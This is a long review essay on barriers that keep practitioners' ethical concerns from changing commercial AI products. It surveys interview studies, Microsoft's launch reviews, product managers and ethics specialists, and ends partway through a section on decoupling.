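# Barriers to acting on ethical concerns in commercial AI development, and the remedies proposed

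## Ethics work in AI product development and how it is studied

AI products can harm people. A hiring tool may rank women below equally qualified men, and a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice. Ethics work, which most companies and researchers call responsible AI, means finding, judging and reducing such harms. It falls partly to practitioners, meaning anyone in a company whose job shapes an AI product, including engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers. Some companies also employ ethics specialists, whose main task is to do ethics work or promote it among colleagues. Since 2019, a growing number of researchers have asked these people why concerns noticed inside a company so often leave the product unchanged. Their answers are hard to follow without some idea of how companies build AI products and who makes which decisions.

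### From idea to launch

*Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) describes a nine-stage workflow for machine learning, in which a program picks up statistical patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The researchers interviewed 14 mostly senior people at Microsoft and surveyed 551 more employees. In the workflow, a team decides what the model should do, collects, cleans and labels data, selects which features of the data the model will use, then trains the model, evaluates it, deploys it and monitors it in use. Teams seldom complete these stages in a single pass. For example, if engineers notice that real-world data differ from the training data, they may collect more data or reconsider the choice of model.

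In 2018, gender bias led Amazon to halt a tool that ranked job applicants, as Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024) recall in *Ethics in AI through the practitioner's view*. When a company builds such a tool, designers and product managers first decide whether machine learning suits the task and what the model should predict. A "good applicant" might mean someone whom the company's managers hired in the past, or someone who later did well in the job, and a model trained on past hiring also learns the managers' prejudices. The choice of records determines whose careers are used as examples. Engineers, subject experts or paid online workers then label each record with the supposedly right answer, and the model is trained to match their judgement. Data scientists choose which facts about an applicant the model may use. Deleting the applicant's sex is not enough to prevent bias, because other facts,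 such as attendance at a women's college, can indicate it. At evaluation, engineers test the model against metrics that they chose beforehand. One overall accuracy figure can hide a large gap between men and women, so somebody has to ask for the figures by group. If the gap is discovered only then, its cause may lie several stages back, in a definition of the good applicant that nobody on the team has the time or authority to change.

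No single person makes all these decisions, and a data scientist who spots a problem in the labels may have no say over the launch date. Of the employees who answered Amershi and colleagues' survey, 42% worked in data and applied science, 32% in software engineering and 17% in program management. Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners about how data scientists and software engineers work together, and listed fairness and explainability among the unfamiliar requirements that make this harder.

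Some companies require products to pass a launch review between evaluation and release, though the reviewers may or may not have the power to stop a launch. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes one such review in detail. Employees answer a short set of factual questions about their product, and the answers determine which requirements apply. The product also goes through a "Sensitive Use" review if foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews. A council of corporate vice presidents, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, oversees the programme, and "champions" inside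 the product groups help with daily practice.

Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's own health records, went through such a review. The product team and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI worried, among other things, that users leave out important facts. For example, someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight. The team therefore made the product ask follow-up questions. Members of the public and more than 250 clinicians evaluated it before a limited release to selected American adults in May 2026. All this is Microsoft's own account, and the number of reviews does not show how often reviewers delayed or refused a launch.

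Monitoring raises its own ethical questions, chiefly about which complaints count. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In the company's breakdown of cases by impact, 28% are labelled "not a vulnerability". The company wrote the categories, so the people responsible for the product also decide what can count as a problem with it.

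The 2019 workflow assumes that a team trains its own model, but many teams now send requests to a large language model, a system that another company has trained on vast amounts of text, and build a product around the replies. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work mostly in this way, including designers, software engineers, data scientists and two marketing professionals. The supplier now does most of the data collection and training, out of the product team's sight. The team still decides whether to use a language model at all and, if it does, controls the instructions it gives the model, the documents the system looks up and the user interface. For *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), researchers interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology organisations about the decision to use a language model. They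 came to see it as a question of where to place the model in relation to human work, including who checks its output and who is accountable for it.

Evaluation has suffered most from the change. Teams that train a model normally set aside data to test it, but teams that rent one can skip this step. *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (2026) reports that, among eight engineers interviewed, those without a machine learning background tried a product out by hand, shipped it, and relied on usage figures and complaints to learn how good it was. That sample is small, but Van der Maden and colleagues cite a larger study at Microsoft, with 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms.

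The teams that Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed relied on "vibe checks", informal readings of sample outputs. The researchers defend these checks as a sensible response to systems whose output varies from one run to the next, and would rather make them systematic than replace them. They describe a harder problem after the checks, when teams have evidence that something is wrong but don't know what to fix, because they cannot tell whether the fault lies in the instructions, the document search or the model itself. One of their examples is a product that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients, where an error could reverse a diagnosis. Informal checks are probably less useful for ethics work than for general quality, since a few colleagues reading outputs will tend to miss harms to people unlike themselves.

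### The principles of the late 2010s

Companies began to publish statements of AI principles in the late 2010s, amid public criticism. In 2018, the year Amazon halted its recruitment tool, a widely cited study showed that commercial facial recognition worked better on white men than on black women. Microsoft commissioned a human rights assessment of AI that year and turned its principles into a first internal standard in 2019. Governments and professional bodies wrote principles too. Researchers soon began comparing these documents, and Pant and colleagues cite reviews of 84, 36 and 22 of them. The review of 84 found that most discussion centred on transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. Few of the documents provided for oversight or enforcement.

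Earlier research on corporate ethics gave reason for scepticism about AI companies' principles. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025) cites a study of America's thousand largest companies in the 1990s, which found that most had adopted inexpensive measures such as ethics codes but differed greatly in how far they put the codes into practice. Management scholars call this loose connection between policy and practice decoupling. Researchers wanted to know whether AI companies' new principles were also decoupled from practice, so they asked the people who were supposed to apply them. One practitioner in the studies that Pant and colleagues collected had received two hundred pages of European guidance and wondered "in reality, what can be applied?"

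### A review of 161 studies

The fullest collection of this research is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026). They started with 45 papers they already knew, then ran keyword searches in four computer science databases and narrower searches in medical and social science databases. They then followed citations to and from the papers they had found until they found nothing new. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, concern AI in industry, and report what practitioners told or showed the researchers. These criteria excluded papers that only propose a tool and studies confined to the public sector. The search ran to August 2025 and produced 161 papers, the earliest from 2019. Two of the reviewers annotated the papers and sorted the findings into themes, which the whole group then discussed and revised.

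The review is careful, but all nine reviewers had published papers that qualified for inclusion, and five of them work at Microsoft Research. They started from papers they knew and followed the citations, which favours their own research community, though the keyword searches partly offset this.

An earlier review by Pant and colleagues shows how a review's definitions limit what it can find. It covered only people involved in technical development and left out managers, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The review can therefore report what engineers think of their managers' priorities, but not how the managers came to set them. Pant and colleagues screened 683 papers, found 13 that were relevant, and brought the total to 38 by following citations.

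The research designs that Deng and colleagues counted are very unevenly spread:

| Design | Papers | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry (watching and questioning people as they work) | 3 | not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

Some papers appear twice, since 18 of the workshop papers also used interviews. Given that overlap, at least 14 of the 161 papers must have used a design outside the table. The averages need caution. For interviews, Deng and colleagues give a standard deviation of 25.79 participants, but it cannot exceed about 21 with an average of 27 and the range they give of 12 to 55. These details do not affect the general picture. Researchers have mostly asked practitioners what happens, have seldom watched them work, and have hardly ever changed something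 to see what difference it made. An interview is good evidence of how a practitioner understands a refusal from management, but weaker evidence of why management refused, and weaker still of what would have changed the decision.

The research also has a geographic gap, with only nine papers including participants from Asia. The review gives two conflicting figures for the United States: 130 of the 161 papers, or about 80%, in one passage, and 38.42% in another. The lower figure may be a share of something other than papers, but Deng and colleagues do not explain it, and neither number is safe to rely on. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, such as those that score loan or job applicants, and few deal with generative AI. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study the laboratories that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.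 They also want to hear more from executives, lawyers, product managers and procurement staff.

### What stands in the way

Deng and colleagues report that practice has improved since the earliest studies but that barriers remain, which they sort into four groups. One is a lack of knowledge and training, described in more than 120 papers. For instance, practitioners who use software to test a model for unfairness often do not understand how the software's measures differ. Suppose that 50 of 100 male applicants and 25 of 100 female applicants are qualified, and that a hiring tool selects exactly those 75 people. The tool passes a test of equal opportunity, which compares the selection rates of qualified men and qualified women. It does badly on a test of disparate impact, which compares the selection rates of all men and all women, because it selects women at half the rate of men. Practitioners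 who do not understand this difference cannot tell the company which result should concern it.

More than 120 papers also report a lack of organisational support, which Deng and colleagues call perhaps the most salient challenge. Companies put speed and profit ahead of ethics work, give it few staff, and expect it to fit timetables and budgets that model developers or product teams set. Start-ups have even less capacity for ethics work.

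More than 100 papers criticize remedies as too general to use. A guideline to be fair gives little help to someone choosing data for a hospital, and most software tools examine a finished model's output but not earlier decisions, such as what to predict and how to label the data. The remaining group of barriers, for which Deng and colleagues give no count, concerns outsiders. Subject experts are expensive and busy, privacy rules keep hospital developers from sharing data with clinicians, and the contract workers who label data have few ways to report a problem with their instructions. When one company builds on another's model, each may have information the other needs to find a harm.

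These totals count papers, not people, so "more than 120 of 161 papers" does not mean that three-quarters of practitioners face the barrier. If 100 interview studies had 27 participants each and one person in every study mentioned a lack of training, the barrier would appear in all 100 papers, even though fewer than 4% of participants had mentioned it. The count would still be 100 if every participant had. The selection of papers also skews the totals, because the keyword search looked for abstracts containing "practices", "perceptions", "needs" or "challenges", and studies that ask about challenges tend to find them. The counts establish that a barrier turns up in many settings and over many years, but they cannot establish how common it is, how much harm it does, or whether missing knowledge matters more than missing support.

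Ruster divides the literature differently, into perceived neutrality, power to act, modularity and supply chains, and organisational culture. Organisational culture overlaps heavily with Deng and colleagues' lack of organisational support, and they treat supply chains as part of the difficulty with outsiders. Their scheme has no heading for perceived neutrality, the belief that the maker of a tool bears no responsibility for its use. A practitioner with ample training and time may still hold that belief. Ruster also gives power to act its own heading, relying on a 2023 study by David Widder and colleagues. The software engineers in that study could identify a wide range of ethical concerns without a checklist, but many had no safe way to act on them because they feared for their income, future jobs or visas. Ruster, in turn, has no heading for missing knowledge. The disagreement matters for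 remedies because training and better tools should help engineers who cannot recognise an unfair model, but will do little for engineers who recognise one and cannot safely object. Each diagnosis probably fits a different kind of problem. Engineers need no statistics to see that a product will serve a purpose they find wrong, but they need a fair amount to choose between equal opportunity and disparate impact.

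## Interviews with engineers, data scientists and product managers

Most of the evidence for either diagnosis, that practitioners lack knowledge or that they lack power, comes from asking them what became of their concerns. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, appear to have been the first to do this systematically in companies. They interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 more. In the main round of interviews, practitioners went through each stage of their work and recalled times when their team had discovered a fairness problem. They then imagined returning to that moment with an oracle that could answer any question. The researchers hoped this would let them describe what they needed, whether or not existing software could provide it.

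The answers suggested that academics were working on a somewhat different problem. Academics had mostly written algorithms that correct an unfair model without changing its training data, whereas most interviewees' teams thought data collection was the most important place to intervene. The algorithms usually required each person's race, sex or other sensitive characteristic, but companies often had such information only at a coarser level than the individual. Many teams also struggled to guess which groups their product might fail. A team could therefore suspect a problem and want to fix it, but have no way to find out how bad it was. Later interviewers asked more about practitioners' companies and heard mostly about organisational barriers.

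### Guidance too abstract to apply

*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) examines how teams carry out disaggregated evaluation, which means breaking a model's results down by group to check that it works equally well for everyone. The study held interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Practitioners had trouble choosing the measure of performance, deciding which groups to compare, and finding data about those groups. Guidance that only states the principle leaves teams to solve these problems themselves, and commercial priorities tend to guide their choices. Madaio and colleagues found that teams prioritised customers over marginalised groups because of business needs, so a check meant to find neglected users can end up covering the people the company already knows best.

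Principles can also conflict. Griffin, Green and Welie (2024), in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, interviewed 40 developers around the world. One had seen guidance change from advising companies against collecting data on race unless a product needed it to encouraging them to make products work equally well for all races. To follow the new advice, the developer would have to infer people's race from other data, which is also ethically doubtful. This developer could ask the company's policy staff, but only four of the 40 had access to experts of any kind, and none had consulted an ethics code or said they would.

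For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs, about half of them product managers, on the responsible use of generative AI. In the survey, 76.57% ticked a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like as a challenge, compared with 46.20% for a lack of resources or tools and 39.27% for a lack of training. The top figure is hard to take at face value because 27.39% ticked "none". The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least a dozen people must have reported both no challenges and this one. In the interviews, one product manager described the lack of clarity in more detail, saying that many people do not know what to test, why they should test it, or how to think about the harm a product might do. Someone in that position may well be worried about a product but cannot turn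 the worry into a task that a team could schedule.

### Unclear responsibility

Product managers set a team's priorities and stand between it and senior management. In earlier studies, engineers and ethics specialists described them as gatekeepers who decide whether an ethical concern goes any further. The product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves more as guardrails, upholding standards that came from above and looking to more senior managers for difficult decisions. Some, usually in larger companies, assumed that a specialist team had already dealt with ethics. One said a launch involved so many teams and so much bureaucracy that he trusted his colleagues to have approved the tool he was using.

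An ethical concern can go unaddressed without anyone rejecting it. The engineer who notices a problem expects the product manager to weigh it, and the product manager assumes that a reviewer already has. Extra reviewers may make this worse if nobody has told them what to look for, because each added approval gives everyone else another reason to be less careful.

Philosophers call such cases "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that nobody seems answerable for it. *Excuses, Excuses*, an analysis that draws on existing studies of developers, reports that they accept responsibility for more than their narrow role but lack a community that could scrutinise their choices. The answers that Griffin and colleagues collected support this finding. Asked where they had gone, or would go, with an ethical dilemma, 15 of the 40 developers named trusted colleagues,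 11 named their managers and nine said there was nowhere to go. Colleagues are easy to ask, but Griffin's team doubts that many of them have the skill to help. Only one developer would have asked the people whom the system affects. A roboticist said that nobody asks developers how they have considered ethics until after development, and then only if people complain.

### Deadlines and performance metrics

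Promotion often depends on launching products. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that a person whose product cannot ship cannot get promoted, and that a company that blocks launches without explaining how to proceed is heading for disaster. This complaint is about launch reviews as well as incentives. Another said that employees look at their targets and see only growth and speed. If a product manager's targets do not mention harm, time spent looking for it does not help meet them.

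Under these conditions, 46.9% of the 303 survey respondents had taken steps to protect data privacy, 42.6% had taken ethics training and 38.3% had asked about the limitations of a model or its data. Fewer had tested for bias (30.0%), audited a generative AI tool (25.4%) or done adversarial testing (14.2%), which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Smith and colleagues explain that people prefer measures that need few resources and that one person can take without permission or delay. Training does not quite fit this explanation, because they class it as resource-intensive and yet it comes second. Perhaps it is common because it does not delay a product launch, however much the company pays for it.

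Respondents also reported whether their companies had committed leaders, ethical principles, a policy on generative AI and clear incentives. Those who reported committed leaders, principles or policies were more likely to report each of the eight practices. Clear incentives were associated with six of the practices, but not reliably with data privacy or transparency measures, which an individual can manage alone.

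Smith and colleagues write that such conditions make some practices up to fourteen times more likely, but this overstates the result because their figures are odds ratios. Odds are the share of people who did something divided by the share who did not. If 20% of respondents without company principles had taken ethics training, the reported odds ratio of 7.06 for principles and training would put the share among those with principles at about 64%, roughly three times as high. The figures also do not show that principles caused the training. A company may introduce both in one programme, as Smith and colleagues suggest, and an employee who cares about ethics is more likely to notice either.

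A data scientist in Griffin and colleagues' study recalled being fairly sure what the team ought to do, but the company had made commitments to customers and there was no time, so discussion moved from the right course of action to making the product look good on paper and releasing it on schedule. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral study based on interviews with nine AI practitioners, also reports pressure to put speed ahead of reflection and weak enforcement of ethical standards. Some of the pressure has little to do with managers. Several of Griffin and colleagues' developers said that just getting a system to run took up most of their attention, and one mentioned struggling for six hours with a single software package.

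### Lack of authority

For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people in 2022 about their ethical concerns with software they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. The researchers left "ethics" undefined so that engineers could raise whatever troubled them. The study was not limited to AI, though most interviewees had built "smart" systems of some kind. The concerns ranged in scope from a bug, to a feature the company wanted, to a whole product, to the company's reason for existing. Engineers found it harder to get anything done about concerns with a wider scope.

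Ethical concerns about bugs could be easy to resolve. One engineer reported a possible error in simulations of construction cranes. Several well-publicised crane accidents had happened recently, so colleagues welcomed the warning, investigated and found a mistake in data entry. The company already wanted accurate simulations, so addressing the concern required nothing more of it.

The same engineer had a very different experience with a feature that a client wanted, which would round off the GPS coordinates of houses when deciding who could have flood insurance. He saw that this would wrongly refuse some people near a boundary, and suggested a third answer, "maybe", that would prompt a closer look. The client told him that she did not care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Another engineer had to add location tracking to an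 app that workers installed on their personal phones. He proposed switching the tracking off whenever someone left the site. His manager agreed about the privacy problem but refused because the change was too much work. Neither engineer needed help to spot the harm or design a remedy, but the second could not assign anyone's time to the fix.

Developers sometimes cannot prove an ethical concern because they lack the authority to get the evidence. One developer told Griffin and colleagues that nobody takes an ethical question seriously without proof, and that proof requires access to data, which the company controls. Even proof may not be enough. Another developer worked on a model that set credit limits for first-time borrowers, for whom the bank had only demographic data. Analysis showed that the model set much lower limits for women than for men. The developer took this to a manager, who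 replied, "it is what it is".

Most engineers see no point in raising an ethical concern about the business itself. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees, who worked for a payday lender, said that raising his concern would have meant asking the founders to close the company.

Practitioners who raise ethical concerns sometimes prevail. A researcher who feared that a facial identification project would end up as a surveillance tool persuaded managers to build facial verification instead, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He argued that the team was too small for identification, the harder task. An engineer on hospital software refused to release a rushed update and invited his manager to fire him, and the company reconsidered. The researcher had a commercial reason for the change as well as an ethical one, and the engineer had enough leverage not to need one.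 Practitioners who have neither seem to be in a weak position, even when their ethical case is good.

### The personal cost of speaking up

Speaking up is much riskier for some people than for others. Engineers in Widder and colleagues' study mentioned dependants, illness and high prices as reasons to stay silent, and savings or supportive parents as reasons they could speak up. One had inherited life insurance money when his father died and no longer needed the salary. People on an American H-1B visa, which depends on having an employer, may have to leave the country if they lose their job and do not quickly find another. Speaking up can also damage the careers of people who can't be dismissed for it. A director told a contractor who had raised a concern on an aid project that his contract protected him from being fired, but that the aid sector was small and his career in it was pretty much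 over.

One engineer was so upset by what his employer wanted that he vomited in the car park before work. Hostile managers discouraged people from raising concerns, but friendly ones could have the same effect. One interviewee found it easier to object while working remotely, because he cared less about his manager's opinion of him.

Griffin and colleagues interviewed 40 developers, four of whom described cases in which they knew the right thing to do but could not do it. Three of the four left the team or the company. They did not consider whistleblowing a realistic option, whatever legal protection they may have had. One expected to be sued for breaching a confidentiality agreement if they talked to a journalist, and to be ridiculed or dismissed if they talked to senior managers.

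Leaving or refusing work often doesn't stop the project. One engineer who refused a contract learned that the company had hired someone else, and wondered whether it would have been more ethical to take the work and do it badly. Another respondent, asked to build a system for getting past spam filters, deliberately did the job badly. Resignations occasionally stop a product. One client cancelled a project after a contractor quit, and another interviewee doubted that his former team could finish without him, since he was its only competent software developer. When the team is large and the engineer is easy to replace, the product is more likely to go ahead, leaving the company with one fewer person to object to the next one.

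### Dependence on models supplied by others

A team that builds on another company's model may be unable to trace a problem even when it has the knowledge, time and authority to deal with it. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that he could not tell which biases were in the models available to him, or what values their makers had applied when they added safety measures. Even models advertised as open seldom disclosed enough to show this. In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh called this kind of limit the "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a participant cannot see who else is involved or what they are doing. It also affects suppliers, who may not know that a customer is using their model to choose tenants.

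A product manager who suspects a flaw in a supplier's model can question the supplier, who need not answer. The team cannot retrain the model, but it can add warnings or filters, or drop the model and probably miss the launch date. Suppliers can in turn hold their customers responsible. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interview study of people who work on AI against human trafficking, one technology developer held that ethics is a matter for whoever applies a technology, because its creator can never know how others will use it. If both sides reason this way, each has an excuse to treat the harm as the other's responsibility.

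A team that sells a hiring product can compare its results for men and women without ever seeing the supplier's training data. A limited view of the supplier's work hides the causes of harm much more than the effects, so it may explain why a team failed to repair a harm, but seldom why the team failed to look for one.

### Missing knowledge or missing power

Griffin and colleagues conclude that developers have the will to do right and a good deal of freedom to act on it, but lack the skill to work out what is right. They draw on Aristotle's idea that practical wisdom combines this will and skill. Of the 40 developers they interviewed, 17 said they could pause a project or withdraw part of a system to investigate a possible harm, 13 could take the matter to a manager, and seven said they had no such authority. All but three knew something of the ethical debates in their field, but their training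 had done little to help them with a dilemma. Twelve had encountered ethics at university, only one of them in a course devoted to it, and the training that 16 had received at work covered only research integrity, data security and privacy. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) adds some support from another set of interviews, in which practitioners defined fairness inconsistently and some were unfamiliar with the concept.

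Widder and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if even software engineers, who are well paid and in demand, cannot get their concerns resolved, teaching them to spot more problems will not achieve much. It might do some harm if companies use checklists and toolkits to confine criticism to details of design. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) announces a study with a similar conclusion, *Who Governs the Builders?* Its lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, interviewed engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. They readily identified unfair automated decisions and unexplainable systems, and described safeguards that they wanted but could not introduce. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency", and Vlasceanu says that training individual engineers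 harder will make no difference. The announcement does not say how many engineers were interviewed, and the researchers still plan to test the findings in a larger survey, so it is too early to put much weight on such a broad conclusion.

The findings differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Griffin and colleagues asked developers whether they had ever been unsure what was the ethical thing to do, and 27 said yes. That question invites stories of uncertainty, so the four cases of people who knew what to do but couldn't do it may well be an undercount. Widder and colleagues asked engineers whether they had ever had an ethical concern about their work. An engineer who built something harmful without noticing would have had nothing to report, so ignorance could hardly show up in the answers.

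The two sides also mean different things by knowledge. Interviewers will find plenty of awareness if they ask only whether engineers can recognise an unfair system, and not whether they can choose between measures of fairness. Deng and colleagues report that awareness of ethics work has grown but training is still lacking. In a survey of 421 software developers, described in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. This is compatible with either view, because regret can come long after a launch and does not show what anyone knew at the time.

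The bank's credit model is probably the best example of how the two barriers interact. The team needed skill to find that the model led the bank to lend less to women, but after the manager's answer, more skill would not have helped. With a more willing manager, the team would still have faced a hard technical question about what fair lending means for people with no credit history. A company that offers only training, or only a hotline for complaints, may therefore see no improvement because the other barrier remains, and wrongly conclude that the remedy was worthless.

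Each view implies a different kind of training. Griffin and colleagues want ethics in every module of a computer science degree, and they favour having experts work alongside developers in companies. All 38 developers they asked about ethics training thought people in their field should have it, but many disliked the idea of a separate course, and one said fellow students would have skipped it. Widder and colleagues would teach students how to present a concern as a risk to the product, how to choose an employer, and how to organise with colleagues. They cite a review which found that fewer than a quarter of university courses on technology ethics touched on topics such as business models and marketing. The two groups' views are closer than their conclusions suggest, since Griffin and colleagues also raise the possibility of licensing AI developers, partly to protect those who speak up. Neither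 group tested the training it recommends.

### An objection to the idea of a gap

Both diagnoses assume that a practitioner first has a concern and then meets a barrier. Do-Ngoc and Carmel think this picture of a gap between principles and practice leaves out how people come to see something as an ethical concern. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they interviewed 14 people who design, evaluate or govern AI systems against human trafficking. Some had commercial roles, including one whose platform rates the risk of exploitation in companies' supply chains, but others came from law enforcement, research and organisations that support survivors. Few of them resemble members of an ordinary product team. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose this field because everyone in it wants to end exploitation, so the profit motive cannot explain all of the disagreements within it.

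The interviewees disagreed sharply about privacy. One works for an organisation that runs a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation. Its designers assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot has no accounts, does not collect internet addresses and resets after two hours of inactivity. Another interviewee, who investigates crime on the dark web, saw personal data as the way to find victims and strict protection of it as a hindrance. For this investigator, privacy meant keeping the data safe once it was collected. The two had understood the principle differently from the start, so it would be odd to say that either had failed to put it into practice.

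Do-Ngoc and Carmel follow concerns through four stages: people perceive a problem, judge how much it matters, act on it if they can, and either build their answer into the system or fail to. Most discussion of barriers begins at the third stage, when people try to act, but some people hardly have a concern to act on. For example, an interviewee in data-driven investigations had almost nothing to add when asked whether the use of demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling.

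It's a useful correction, especially for anyone who reads the absence of complaints as a sign that all is well, but it is less convincing as a replacement for the idea of a gap, because the same interviews contain familiar gaps. One participant wanted to work closely with the people who would use a tool for detecting forced labour, had neither the money nor the mandate to do so, and lost motivation. The interviewee from the supply-chain platform said that revenue had to come first. There also seems to be a gap when a manager agrees that tracking workers at home is intrusive, then turns down the fix as too much work. With 14 people spread over so many kinds of organisation, it is also difficult to separate the influence of a profession from that of a particular job or personality. One participant who built tools for police and border agencies worried a good deal about biased data and surveillance.

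### How far to trust the accounts

Interviews let people describe a sequence of events and their reasons at each step, which anyone designing a remedy needs to know. Some of the most useful findings, such as that a friendly boss can be harder to contradict, are things few researchers would have thought to put in a questionnaire. Interviews are much worse at showing how often something happens, partly because of how researchers found their participants.

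| Study | How participants came to take part |
|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | Researchers approached teams whose products the press had called unfair, wrote to contacts at over 30 companies and asked for referrals |
| Widder and colleagues | Engineers responded to posts on Twitter, programming forums and the Stack Overflow blog, or met the researchers at a developer meetup |
| Griffin and colleagues | Developers agreed to a request on LinkedIn to talk about the ethics of their work |
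| Smith and colleagues, interviews | A large Californian technology company sent the invitation to its employees and partners, and interviewees suggested others |
| Smith and colleagues, survey | Members of a paid online panel received $4 each |

These samples probably include few people who find ethics boring, which would make concern look more common than it is. They probably also include few people who are afraid to talk, which would make the barriers look milder. Many of Holstein and colleagues' contacts declined an interview because they feared that their company's name would reach the press or that they might give away trade secrets. There is no way to tell which of these two biases is larger. Widder and colleagues state that their results cannot show how common any concern is, and the same caution applies to a count such as 27 out of 40. The survey of product managers, part of a study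 funded by Google, has more respondents, but many of them work in marketing or design, and "using" generative AI could mean no more than having a chatbot at work.

Nearly everyone in these interviews places the obstacle with someone else. Engineers blame product managers, product managers blame senior leaders, customers blame suppliers and one supplier blames the customer. Much of this may be true, but Widder and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may flatter themselves or reinterpret the past once they know how things turned out. Holstein and colleagues tried, where they could, to interview people in different roles on the same team, which gives some check on any one person's account. The engineer's account of the flood insurance dispute has no such check because nobody interviewed his client, who may have had a budget or a contract that left her no choice.

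## Interviews with people employed to do ethics work

Product managers who assume that a specialist team has dealt with ethics may overestimate what such a team can do. An ethics specialist can usually examine a product and recommend changes, but the product team decides whether to make them. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) quotes a specialist whose team had its own product managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find products to work on. Specialists in this position have to persuade colleagues who are mostly free to ignore them.

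### The first "ethics owners"

Technology companies created many ethics jobs in the late 2010s, after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's part in the 2016 American election. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. All but two had some formal responsibility for ethics. The researchers called them "ethics owners", after the corporate term "owner" for someone who oversees a project across several departments. One of them, at a business software company, turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into practical guidance on which customers to refuse.

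The job was badly defined, and interviewees did not know whether ethics belonged with lawyers, researchers, designers or the staff who moderate content, or which executive they should report to. When ethics owners from different companies met, they nearly always discussed how to add some measure of ethics to employees' annual reviews, which rewarded revenue, launches and clicks.

Metcalf and colleagues argue that three beliefs common in the industry limited what ethics owners could attempt. Faith in the market meant that ethics work must not hurt profits. One research leader said that people would skip any process they saw as a roadblock that added no value, because nothing obliged them to follow it. Faith in technical solutions led companies to look for a checklist or software package that would settle ethical questions permanently. Faith in meritocracy made engineers the judges of whether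 a feared harm was realistic, so they could dismiss it.

The researchers also warned that ethics procedures could make things worse. They drew on Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which NASA's engineers and managers followed risk procedures conscientiously and gradually came to treat signs of danger as normal. They also worried that companies publicise their responses to scandals but rarely discuss products they decided not to launch. Companies therefore copy one another's visible gestures and have little chance to learn from one another's good decisions. In 2019 these were mostly predictions, and Metcalf and colleagues said it was too early to know whether the new roles would change the companies. Later interviewers could ask specialists what had happened to their recommendations.

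### How a principle fails to reach a product

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) explain their findings using the idea of decoupling, which comes from institutional theory, the sociology of how organisations take on the forms that society expects of them. In the 1970s, sociologists argued that organisations maintain rules and departments that have little to do with their daily work because these make them look legitimate. Courts, insurers and investors see a firm with a safety department as responsible, whether or not the department prevents accidents. But enforcing every rule would get in the way of the work, so organisations decouple the two by keeping goals vague, not inspecting results and leaving employees to sort out conflicts informally. This doesn't require anyone to lie, and it works best when everyone assumes that their colleagues are acting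 in good faith.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, employees ignore the policy, as when a company promises to test its products for bias but nobody runs the tests. In means-ends decoupling, employees follow the policy but it does little to achieve its supposed goal, as when a company runs the tests but launches the product regardless of the outcome. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to means-ends decoupling because its results are hard to measure and the pressure for it comes largely from outside the company.

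Suppose a company publishes a principle that its products should treat people fairly. The principle does not define how large a difference between groups is unfair, so the company hires specialists to work this out, but gives them no say over launches. The specialists must first find out what product teams are building, and one of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that teams sometimes kept release dates secret. If the specialists hear of a product in time, they must test it. Another interviewee's team had to write scripts to collect a product's outputs because the product team would not provide proper access to the system. If the specialists find a large gap between groups, the product manager can delay the launch, leave the repair for a later release or choose a quick fix. If the manager leaves the repair for later and nobody measures the gap again, the company can truthfully report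 that it has a fairness principle, a team of specialists and a test, even though the product is no fairer.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ali and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had worked on ethics initiatives at technology companies and four people in machine learning who had no such focus. They had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

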